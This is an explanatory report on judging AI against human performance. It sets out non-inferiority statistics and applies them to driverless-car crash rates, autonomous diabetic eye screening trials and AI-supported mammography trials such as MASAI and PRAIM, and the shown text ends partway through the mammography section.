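# Human Parity as a Safety Standard for AI in Medicine, Aviation, Content Moderation and General-Purpose Agents

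## What it means to require AI to be as safe as a human

Under a human-parity criterion, a regulator, buyer or developer accepts an AI system if it does at least as well as humans at the same task. To apply it, someone has to measure how often the AI and humans each make errors, and decide how close the two rates must be. Most people know the rule from self-driving cars. Hospitals, aviation authorities, social media companies and employers now face the same question about other kinds of AI, but few of them have failures that are as easy to count as car crashes.

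In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules require the automated system to match or exceed a competent human driver. Driving suits such a rule because crashes per mile means roughly the same thing for human and automated drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, used that measure. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo's driverless taxis had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles in four US cities from 2021 to 2024, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

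### What a parity claim has to fix

The phrase "as safe as a human" does not specify the comparator, which is the person, team or existing process against which an evaluator judges the AI. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Great Britain, proposed three possible comparators for self-driving cars: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver, whom the car would have to beat overall. The British government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes the careful and competent driver. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. British law can therefore require both that self-driving vehicles match careful drivers and that the roads become safer overall, since replacing average drivers with cars as safe as careful drivers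 would achieve both.

Waymo compares its cars with the average driver, so its figures do not directly show whether the cars meet the British standard, which is the safety of a careful and competent driver. Police crash records probably cannot show this either, because they combine crashes involving sober and drunk drivers.

Outside driving, the choice of human comparator is wider. It could be a leading specialist, or the particular worker whom the AI would replace, who may be a tired generalist with forty more scans to read. It could also be a team, such as the pair of radiologists in MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. For general-purpose agents, which carry out many kinds of office and software work, it is hard even to find suitable humans to test.

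The evaluator must also choose whether to judge the AI alone, the human alone or the two working together. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues for judging them together, by measuring how much safer the whole arrangement becomes once an AI checks people's work. Judging the AI alone and judging the combination can give opposite verdicts. Suppose a doctor misses 10% of tumours and an AI misses 15%. Judged alone, the AI fails. But if the doctor follows up everything that either of them flags, and their misses are unrelated, the pair misses only 1.5%. If the AI misses every tumour the doctor misses, it adds only false alarms. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often both err on the same case and whether the doctor heeds the AI, neither of which can be worked out from their separate scores.

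The outcome being compared must also be defined carefully, even for driving. Until 2025, US rules required companies to report a self-driving car scraping its underside on a car park ramp as a crash, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. IIHS researchers therefore read the companies' reports and kept only the crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. These made up 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. The measured difference from human drivers also depends on which kind of crash is counted. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than among human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with injuries there. Both figures may well be right, since they cover different periods (Waymo's run to June 2026) and are adjusted differently.

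British officials do not plan to use crash counts when they first authorise a vehicle. Trials are too small to yield statistically significant results, local collision records are patchy, and the results would arrive after the decision. The draft principles in *Automated vehicles* instead describe behaviours that examiners can test before authorisation, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. This is a sensible response to a lack of data, though it assumes that a car which behaves like a careful driver will also crash as rarely as one.

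A parity claim also holds only for the cases in the test. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) describes studies that include very healthy and very sick people but leave out those in between, who are the hardest to diagnose. Statisticians call the resulting error spectrum bias, and it makes the test look more accurate than it is. Waymo deals with the equivalent problem by leaving freeways out of its human benchmark and adjusting for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The resulting comparison is fairer but doesn't cover freeways.

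### Counting errors

To count errors, an evaluator needs a reference standard, which is the best available answer to each case. The evaluator marks both the human and the AI against it. In medicine, this standard might combine laboratory tests with months of follow-up. The FDA insists that it not take into account the result of the test being evaluated. The human's own answer is a poor substitute. If doctors' diagnoses serve as the answer key, the doctors automatically score 100%, and an AI that spots a tumour they missed is marked wrong. Without a reference standard, an evaluator can measure only how often the human and the AI agree, and both may be wrong when they do.

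Two rates describe how a yes-or-no test performs against a reference standard. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. In the table, test A is a worked example from the FDA with 220 people, of whom 51 have the condition. Test B is invented for comparison.

| | Condition present (51) | Condition absent (169) |
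|---|---|---|
| Test A flags | 44 | 1 |
| Test A clears | 7 | 168 |
| Test B flags | 50 | 7 |
| Test B clears | 1 | 162 |

Test A has a sensitivity of 44/51, or 86.3%, and a specificity of 168/169, or 99.4%. Test B has a sensitivity of 98.0% and a specificity of 95.9%. Each makes eight mistakes in 220 cases, but test A misses seven sick people and test B misses one. The tests differ in their error profile, meaning which errors a system makes, on which cases and with what consequences. Which test is safer depends on what happens after the result. If the condition is a fast-growing cancer, most people would choose B. If a positive result leads straight to risky surgery, B's seven needless operations might be worse than several late diagnoses.

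### How close is close enough

Test A's sensitivity was estimated from only 51 sick people. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 74.3% to 93.2%. Any comparison with humans has this kind of uncertainty, so "at least as well" needs a statistical definition.

Drug trials offer a way to define "as safe as a human". Researchers who test a new drug against an established one often want to show that it is not much worse, and the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) sets out how. To apply the method to error rates, researchers subtract the human error rate from the AI's and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference. The AI shows superiority if the whole interval lies below zero, and equivalence if it lies between −Δ and +Δ, where Δ is a small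 difference chosen beforehand. It shows non-inferiority if the upper end of the interval lies below Δ. In that test, Δ is called the non-inferiority margin, and it is the largest amount by which researchers will let the AI's error rate exceed the human one.

When the AI and the humans handle separate groups of cases, the usual large-sample version of the non-inferiority rule is

$$(e_{AI} - e_H) + 1.96\sqrt{\frac{e_{AI}(1-e_{AI})}{n_{AI}} + \frac{e_H(1-e_H)}{n_H}} < \Delta$$

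where each *e* is an observed error rate and each *n* the number of cases in that group, or arm, of the trial. The factor 1.96 gives the 95% interval, and it holds the chance of passing an AI whose true shortfall equals the margin to about 2.5%.

Suppose that humans miss 10% of cancers, the AI misses 10.5%, and the margin is 2 percentage points. With 2,000 cancers in each arm, sampling uncertainty adds about 1.9 points to the observed difference of 0.5, so the upper limit is 2.4 points and the AI fails. With 5,000 in each arm, the upper limit falls to about 1.7 points and the AI passes, although it did slightly worse than the humans in both trials. The AI fails the smaller trial because 2,000 cancers per arm are too few to rule out a shortfall of more than 2 points, which does not show that the AI is too dangerous. If one person in a hundred has the disease, a trial with 5,000 cancers in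 each arm needs half a million people per arm.

In a still larger trial, with 30,000 cancers in each arm and the same miss rates, the interval would run from just above zero to just under 1 point. The AI would still pass, even though the researchers would have good evidence that it is worse than the humans.

Whether an AI counts as being as safe as a human therefore depends on the margin, which someone has to choose by judging how much extra harm is acceptable, because statistics alone cannot determine it. If people miss 10% of cancers, a margin of two percentage points allows the AI to miss up to a fifth more than they do, or 200 more in every 10,000 cancers. The European Medicines Agency wants researchers to set the margin before the trial and to justify it by what the worse performance would mean for patients. It also warns against choosing a margin simply because a trial of affordable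 size could meet it.

An example from outside medicine shows how loose a margin can be. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes an AI that reviews bids for contracts alongside a human. The AI-human pairs were inconsistent in 2.8% of reviews, close to the 3.0% for earlier human-human pairs, but the stated tolerance was 5%. If that applies to the difference between the two rates, as the paper's notation suggests, the AI-human pairs could have been inconsistent in almost 8% of reviews, more than twice the human rate, and still passed. Inconsistency also measures agreement rather than accuracy, so a human and an AI who make the same mistake about a bid count as consistent.

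Another weakness of non-inferiority trials, important for AI, is that sloppy work can help a new product pass, because noise hides real differences. In a trial that aims to show superiority, hiding those differences usually hurts the product. The European Medicines Agency calls a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists "assay sensitivity", and says a non-inferiority result may be uninterpretable if that ability is in doubt. An AI developer could get the same effect as noise by filling a test with easy cases, on which the AI and the doctors both score close to 100%.

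Driving rules that sound alike also differ in whether they require superiority or non-inferiority. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) held that a government may license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. The UN rules allow a car that matches a competent driver. Since a competent driver is safer than the average one, the UN rules are not necessarily weaker.

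### Two alternatives, and the case for parity

An absolute target is a fixed limit on errors or failures that applies however well humans perform. A well-known example is aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites two limits from the British nuclear industry, under which a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that many industries use such a pair of limits and require operators whose risk falls in between to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI can fail an absolute target even if it outperforms every human, or meet one even if it performs worse than humans.

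The fixed number has one clear advantage over comparators, which change over time. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI compare their systems with human performance, their own previous model or competitors' models. If each new model only has to be about as safe as the last, small shortfalls add up, and the total risk can rise substantially without any single comparison showing it.

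The other alternative is to weigh benefits against risks directly. Parity on one outcome leaves out cost, speed and access. An AI that misses slightly more cases than a specialist could still do a great deal of good in a district with no specialist, while one that matches the specialist could do none if it is slower and more expensive. Drug regulators accept this. The European Medicines Agency holds that meeting the margin does not by itself settle whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and that a modest loss of effectiveness may be acceptable in exchange for, say, fewer side effects. However, Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to settings where uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to measure.

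Parity avoids some of that difficulty, since nobody has to put a price on a life or name a tolerable number of deaths. It is also easy to grasp, at least in outline. In public workshops that the British government commissioned, people could readily describe what a "careful and competent driver" does, although they often found the phrase ambiguous.

Its greater merit is that it accounts for the harm existing practice already does. Jonathan Adkins, head of the US Governors Highway Safety Association, complained in Shift into Safe News' *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths human drivers cause. The German commission similarly held that risks engineers cannot remove are no reason to keep automated driving off the roads if the overall balance is good. The British government expects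 that a standard higher than the careful and competent driver would delay self-driving cars and their safety gains.

Waymo's own figures give an idea of the harm such a delay might cause. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had been in about 180 crashes that injured someone, whoever was at fault. A regulator who insisted on no injuries would have stopped them early on. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had about 1,020 such crashes over the same distance in the same cities. The difference represents crashes avoided only to the extent that the taxis replaced trips those drivers would otherwise have made, and some passengers would no doubt have taken the bus.

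## Diabetic eye screening: fixed accuracy thresholds for an AI that diagnoses alone

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness among working-age adults, and most people notice nothing until it is severe. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), software that detects the disease in photographs of the retina. It was the first AI in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image.

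IDx-DR is used in primary care clinics, where usually nobody is trained to examine a retina. A staff member photographs each eye twice, and the software prompts for new images if the quality is too low. Separate detectors then pick out signs of retinopathy, such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their outputs into one result. If the result is "more than mild" retinopathy, which includes swelling at the centre of the retina (macular oedema), the patient should see an eye specialist. Otherwise the patient should return for another test in a year.

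### The trial and its thresholds

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. IDx, which makes the software, funded the trial. Clinic staff with four hours' training took the photographs for the AI. Professional photographers then took a second set, which covered more than twice as much of the retina, and also scanned the retina to measure its thickness. Three expert readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the second set of photographs without seeing the AI's results, and their majority verdict was the reference standard.

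Of the 819 people with usable results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the AI flagged 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621. Midway through the study, the researchers started recruiting people with high blood sugar to find enough cases. After a correction for this, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%, against thresholds of 85% and 82.5% set in advance.

Both estimates exceeded their thresholds, but the formal test was looser than those thresholds suggest. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could well be under 85%. With the same observed sensitivity, the trial would have needed nearly 900 people with the disease, more than four times as many as it had, to show that the true figure was at least 85%. The evidence for specificity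 is stronger, since its whole interval lies above 82.5%.

The thresholds reflected both regulatory requirements and the number of people the researchers expected to enrol, according to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces. The European Medicines Agency's warning about choosing margins to suit an affordable trial applies here too.

### Why not compare it with eye doctors?

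A trial comparing the AI with eye doctors would first have had to choose which doctors to use. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three studies, published between 1993 and 2004, in which ophthalmologists examined patients' eyes through a lens and found 33%, 34% and 73% of the disease, measured against the same grading scale as in the IDx-DR trial. People who grade photographs for a living do much better. England's national screening programme requires its graders to find more than 85% of the disease that needs referral, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Doctors also disagree with one another. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three ophthalmologists gave the same grade to only 58% of eyes.

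A human-parity criterion based on the doctors in either of the two lower studies would have let the FDA approve an AI that missed two thirds of the disease. One based on the English graders would have been about as strict as the 85% threshold. The low figures need some caution because they are old, come from other groups of patients, and suit a company that wants its product to compare well with doctors. Still, a standard that can range from 33% to 85% depending on which humans are chosen gives a regulator little guidance.

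Fixed thresholds avoid that choice. They also suit a clinic that has no eye doctor for the AI to replace. And a reading centre already supplied the trial's reference standard, so the trial could measure the AI's accuracy against it without testing a second group of humans.

The table gives the expected errors among 10,000 patients if 20% have more than mild retinopathy, which is close to the 19.4% among trial participants whom the researchers had not recruited for their high blood sugar. The older studies' specificities are blank because Abràmoff and colleagues cite only the doctors' sensitivities.

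| | Sensitivity | Missed cases | Specificity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, trial estimate | 87.2% | 256 | 90.7% | 744 |
| Thresholds set in advance | 85% | 300 | 82.5% | 1,400 |
| Limits the trial had to rule out | 75% | 500 | 77.5% | 1,800 |
| Ophthalmologists, best older study | 73% | 540 | – | – |
| Ophthalmologists, worst older study | 33% | 1,340 | – | – |
| No examination | 0% | 2,000 | 100% | 0 |

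If 12% of people screened had referable disease, roughly the rate in England, IDx-DR would miss about 154 cases and raise about 818 false alarms per 10,000 people screened. More than four in ten of its positive results would be wrong, compared with three in ten at a prevalence of 20%.

The FDA judged these errors tolerable. A false alarm sends someone to an eye examination that people with diabetes should have every year anyway. A missed case matters more, but retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later test may still find it. The trial results support the FDA's reasoning, since the AI flagged every participant whose retinopathy was beyond the mildest grade that counted as disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form.

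Repeating the test straight away would achieve much less. In a separate study for the FDA, 24 people each went through the whole procedure ten times, and 23 of them got the same result every time. If the AI misses someone's retinopathy today, it will probably miss it tomorrow too. A later test can catch it only if the disease has got worse and the patient comes back.

### Results in clinics

Accuracy figures leave out patients for whom the AI gives no answer. In the trial, 33 of 852 people (4%) got a result of "insufficient quality", even after up to six attempts and drops to widen the pupils. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* covers two years of IDx-DR's routine use, in which 209 of 1,350 patients (15%) had images the software could not grade. Two retina specialists agreed with all 795 all-clears the software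 gave, but they read the same images it did, so they could not have seen disease outside those images, whereas the trial's reading centre could.

For a clinic, an ungradable image is much like a false alarm, because the patient needs a retest or a referral. Suppose 15% of healthy patients have ungradable images and the AI clears 90.7% of the rest. About 77% of healthy patients would then get an all-clear, fewer than the 82.5% that the threshold implies. Humans can often read images that software rejects. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Google's system could not grade 20.9% of patients' images for retinopathy, compared with 13.1% for human graders.

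Google had encountered this problem earlier in Thailand. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. They found that the system needed better images than the clinics could easily produce. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly in poor light.

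A later Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), compared the AI with retina specialists in 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The AI found 91.4% of sight-threatening disease and the specialists found 84.8%, with almost identical specificity, so the AI would pass a parity test. But it rejected between 8% and 39% of images, according to Retinal Physician, and poor connections and disrupted routines made screening harder.

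Accepting lower-quality images creates a different risk: the AI may give diagnoses that the images are too poor to support. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes another system, in India, that accepted all but four of 686 eyes, although human graders considered 50 of them ungradable. The system detected 78.9% of referable retinopathy but only 26.5% of macular oedema.

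### When the alternative is no examination

Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get the eye examinations that doctors recommend. A Danish registry study cited in *Patient acceptance of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* found that 26.6% of people with type 2 diabetes had no recorded screening in six years. For people who go unscreened, the realistic comparison is between an AI examination and no examination.

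Of the same 10,000 patients, 2,000 have the disease. If half of the patients see an ophthalmologist who finds 73% of cases, 730 people get a diagnosis. If IDx-DR tests everyone during an ordinary clinic visit, it flags 1,744 of the 2,000. Even if the ophthalmologist found all 1,000 cases in that half, an AI that tested everyone would find more with any sensitivity above 50%. This is a strong argument for deploying a fairly good AI, but using it as an acceptance rule would mean approving some very bad ones, since almost any test finds more disease than no test.

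Some patients also skip seeing an eye doctor because the AI gave them an all-clear. They miss a wider examination, since IDx-DR looks only for retinopathy. In the trial it did not flag 6 of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. The FDA therefore requires a warning that the test does not replace screening for other eye diseases. The overall harm depends largely on how many patients skip their eye examination after a negative result, which an accuracy trial cannot measure.

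Trials show that AI gets more people examined. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned young people with diabetes to an immediate AI test or a referral. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 22% of the referral group.

The largest recent trial took place in Tanzania, with 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that, among those who needed referral, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% under standard screening. Faster results probably explain much of the difference. As ICEH's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* describes, the AI group got results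 and counselling face to face, while the others waited weeks for a phone call. On-site human graders might have had much the same effect, if Tanzania had enough of them.

None of these results shows that fewer people went blind. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening in preventing vision loss from diabetes*, a model on the maker's website, estimates vision loss after five years at 1,535 per 100,000 people with AI screening and 1,625 with examinations by eye-care providers. The difference of 90 people per 100,000 is far smaller than the extra detections might suggest.

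### Should an AI make fewer mistakes than a doctor?

*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis from X-rays that got its first patient at a Copenhagen hospital wrong. The researchers then asked colleagues in the radiology department what error rates they would accept on this task from human readers and from an AI. The answers from 44 people averaged 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI.

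In earlier tests against experts, human readers had made errors on 10–14% of such X-rays and this AI on 13%. Colleagues of the human readers would accept roughly that error rate from them, but the AI's rate was nearly twice what those colleagues would accept from it.

The poll was small, informal and limited to one hospital, and the respondents included secretaries and administrative staff. Everyone answered the question about humans first. The researchers excluded one person who would have accepted errors in 30% of cases from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person changes the averages to about 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI, a smaller gap in the same direction.

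Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that people forgive a co-worker they know and like more readily than a machine. That may explain the double standard, but a patient is no better off when the mistake comes from a likeable doctor. They also point out that most approved medical AI is "locked", so it does not learn from its errors as a new colleague would. This is a reason to look at how the AI performs over several years, including after updates, but it doesn't make an error today any more harmful.

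The fear of strange, unpredictable errors is more justified. If an AI misses advanced disease that any doctor would see, its mistakes may do more harm than an equal number of human ones. A lower overall error rate would not necessarily remove those mistakes, so a separate requirement for severe disease is a better remedy. IDx-DR happened to do well on severe disease.

I think scale is a stronger reason than any of these for holding an AI to a higher standard, and it does not depend on how people feel about machines.

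A doctor's repeated mistake affects only that doctor's patients, but a flaw in IDx-DR could cause the same kind of error in every clinic that uses it. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics do. Close monitoring after release would address this risk more directly than requiring higher average accuracy, because a trial might not include the camera or the patients that expose the flaw.

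A stricter threshold also delays the AI's use. This does the most harm in clinics whose patients otherwise go unexamined, because each year of waiting leaves disease undetected. It does little harm where a good screening programme already exists. Lenskjold and colleagues themselves conclude that AI need not always meet a lower error limit, if it keeps to reasonable standards and helps understaffed departments.

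### What regulators require now

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it created a new category of device, whose makers must test accuracy under realistic conditions and report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals. The rules for the category set no minimum for either, so 85% and 82.5% did not become a general rule. Two more systems for diabetic retinopathy, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, now have FDA clearance. Researchers still commonly judge such systems against a reading centre, as Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) did in three studies of AEYE-DS, reported in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

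Updates can go through a shorter review. According to Innolitics, the FDA cleared a new version of IDx-DR in 2021 as substantially equivalent to the original, based on software and usability tests without new clinical data. Because the FDA compared the new version with the earlier one, small losses in performance could add up over successive updates, as they could with general-purpose AI. However, makers must define in advance how large a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

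In the European Union, manufacturers need a CE mark to sell diagnostic software, but the mark does not seem to guarantee a common level of accuracy. In a 2025 test described in Retinal Physician, Rudnicka and colleagues evaluated eight CE-marked systems on about 200,000 screening visits in London. Sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, so at least one system fell below the 85% that England requires of human graders. Depending on the system, between 4.3% and 61.4% of patients with no visible retinopathy were wrongly flagged.

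Britain's screening programmes have been slower than American clinics to let AI work alone. Scotland has used automated triage since 2011, but England has not adopted it widely. In the arrangement researchers evaluated in England, human graders would check every patient the AI flags and a random 10% of those it clears. No human would look at the images of the other 90% of cleared patients, so the AI would still be diagnosing them alone.

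## Breast cancer screening: trials that test AI against two radiologists

In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists examine every woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). If they disagree, a further reading or discussion, which British centres call arbitration, decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Double reading finds more cancers than single reading but roughly doubles the work, and many programmes are short of radiologists. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, put Britain's shortfall at 30%. AI could take over some of this reading. Researchers can test it against the existing human service, an obvious comparator that the developers of IDx-DR lacked in primary care clinics.

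### Reader studies

Researchers first compared AI with radiologists in reader studies, in which both assess the same stored images. In the best-known one, by McKinney and colleagues in *Nature* in 2020, a Google system outperformed all six radiologists who read a sample of American mammograms. Another system outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists across nine sets of images, according to *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's guidance on AI.

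Reader studies differ from screening in ways that probably hurt the radiologists' performance more than the AI's. Researchers usually add extra cancers so that a few hundred images are enough to measure sensitivity. Routine screening finds about six cancers per 1,000 women, and a radiologist who expects cancer in one case out of four may read quite differently. The radiologists also often work without the woman's records or earlier mammograms, although these can change their decisions. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a British study that added an AI to the usual mammogram readers. It reports that senior readers checked the cases the AI had newly flagged and, after looking at earlier images, dismissed over half of them.

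Stored images also cannot show what would have happened to the patients. When an AI flags a woman whom the original radiologists cleared, researchers often don't know whether she had cancer, because nobody recalled her. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to test AI in live screening.

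Some evidence suggests that these differences matter. Studies often score readers by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case. In a systematic review cited in *ESR Essentials*, AI had an AUC of 0.87 in reader studies of standard mammograms, compared with 0.81 for radiologists. When researchers instead compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made in routine screening, the two performed about equally.

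Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, found no sign that AI performed differently on samples with added cancers than on consecutive patients, although the test was weak because it relied on 14 studies that varied widely. If radiologists do worse in reader studies than in clinical practice and the AI does not, it can match them in a study without being as good as they are in practice.

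### The MASAI trial

MASAI, the Swedish trial, avoided these problems by testing AI in routine screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists without AI. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, with the software's help in spotting suspicious areas. Because a radiologist read every examination, the trial cannot show that the AI by itself is as good as a radiologist.

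The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some were visible on the mammogram but the readers missed them, and others grew later. The table's final results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). Its detection rates come from *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), which takes them from an earlier report on the trial.

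| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also needed 44% less screen reading.

### Why MASAI shows non-inferiority and not superiority

The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the trial had to rule out an interval cancer rate in the AI group more than 1.2 times the rate in the control group. The observed rates amount to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, among roughly 53,000 women each. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88. Counts this small vary a good deal by chance, and the usual approximation for the 95% confidence interval of the ratio is

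$$0.88 \times e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{1/82 + 1/93}} \approx 0.65 \text{ to } 1.18$$

which matches the interval that Gommers and colleagues report. The upper limit of 1.18 is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading is non-inferior. To show superiority, the upper limit would have had to be below 1. The data are compatible with AI-supported reading cutting interval cancers by 35% and also with its raising them by 18%. If it made no difference at all, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time.

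The trial passed narrowly, since by the same calculation two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit above 1.20. It was also small for its purpose. A trial of this size would pass less than a quarter of the time if AI-supported reading were exactly as good as double reading.

Some accounts overstated the results. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases" in interval cancers. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, called the 12% reduction clinically relevant in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). A 12% reduction would matter to patients, but the trial did not establish one. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly described the fall as nonsignificant.

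The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more dangerous kinds, including 43 of the generally more aggressive subtypes compared with 59 in the control group. That is the largest of these differences in relative terms, but it is still compatible with chance by the calculation above. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive only.

### How much the AI does alone

Other studies have given AI a larger or smaller role in reading mammograms. AuntMinnie's *breast ai comparable to radiologist double reading* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 55,581 women in Stockholm, and *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports the study's main result. Eisemann and colleagues ran PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women in Germany. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a trial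 of 31,301 women in Spain, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot. Two British studies tested Google's software on past mammograms, one by Warren and colleagues and the other reported in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

| Study | Arrangement with AI | Comparator | Result for the AI arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One or two radiologists, all with AI | Two radiologists | Interval cancers non-inferior |
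| ScreenTrustCAD | One radiologist plus AI | Two radiologists | 261 cancers found, compared with 250 |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists, one or both with AI | Two radiologists | 17.6% more cancers found, after adjustment |
| Spanish trial | AI alone for low-risk cases, two radiologists with AI for the rest | Two radiologists | 15.2% more cancers found, but recalls failed the test |
| Warren and colleagues | One human reader plus AI, then human arbitration | Two human readers, then arbitration | Sensitivity 49.2%, compared with 48.0% |
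| Google's AI by itself | AI alone | The first human reader | Sensitivity 54.1%, compared with 43.7% |

The sensitivities in the British studies look low because researchers counted every cancer that appeared during 39 months of follow-up, including those found at the next screening round.

In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and the AI read the same mammograms, so the researchers could compare combinations of readers on the same women. All three readers together found 269 cancers. Two radiologists would have missed 19 of these, and one radiologist with the AI would have missed 8. The AI alone was non-inferior to two radiologists in the number of cancers found, but radiologists had also read those images, so no woman relied on the AI alone.

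PRAIM is the largest of these studies, but its evidence is weaker than MASAI's because radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI. The software tagged some examinations as normal in the worklist before anyone opened them. Some radiologists read those in the AI viewer and switched to other software for the rest, which left the control group with more of the suspicious cases. Eisemann and colleagues call this a severe selection bias and had to change their analysis plan. Before adjustment, the detection rate was about 7% higher in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000) than in the control group (6.0). Most of the reported 17.6% increase therefore depends on a statistical correction that random assignment would have made unnecessary. The researchers checked the correction in several ways and got similar results.

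PRAIM also provides more direct evidence, from warnings that the software displayed when a radiologist cleared an examination the AI had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of these warnings, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. However, radiologists also found 20 cancers among the examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. The researchers simulated a programme in which nobody reads the examinations tagged as normal, which made up more than half of the total. It would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, with 15% fewer recalls.

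The Spanish trial tested almost exactly that arrangement, with standard double reading run in parallel for comparison. The AI cleared low-risk examinations by itself, which cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but recalls also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. According to the trial abstract, the recall rate did not meet the test for non-inferiority, although Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports it as a pass.

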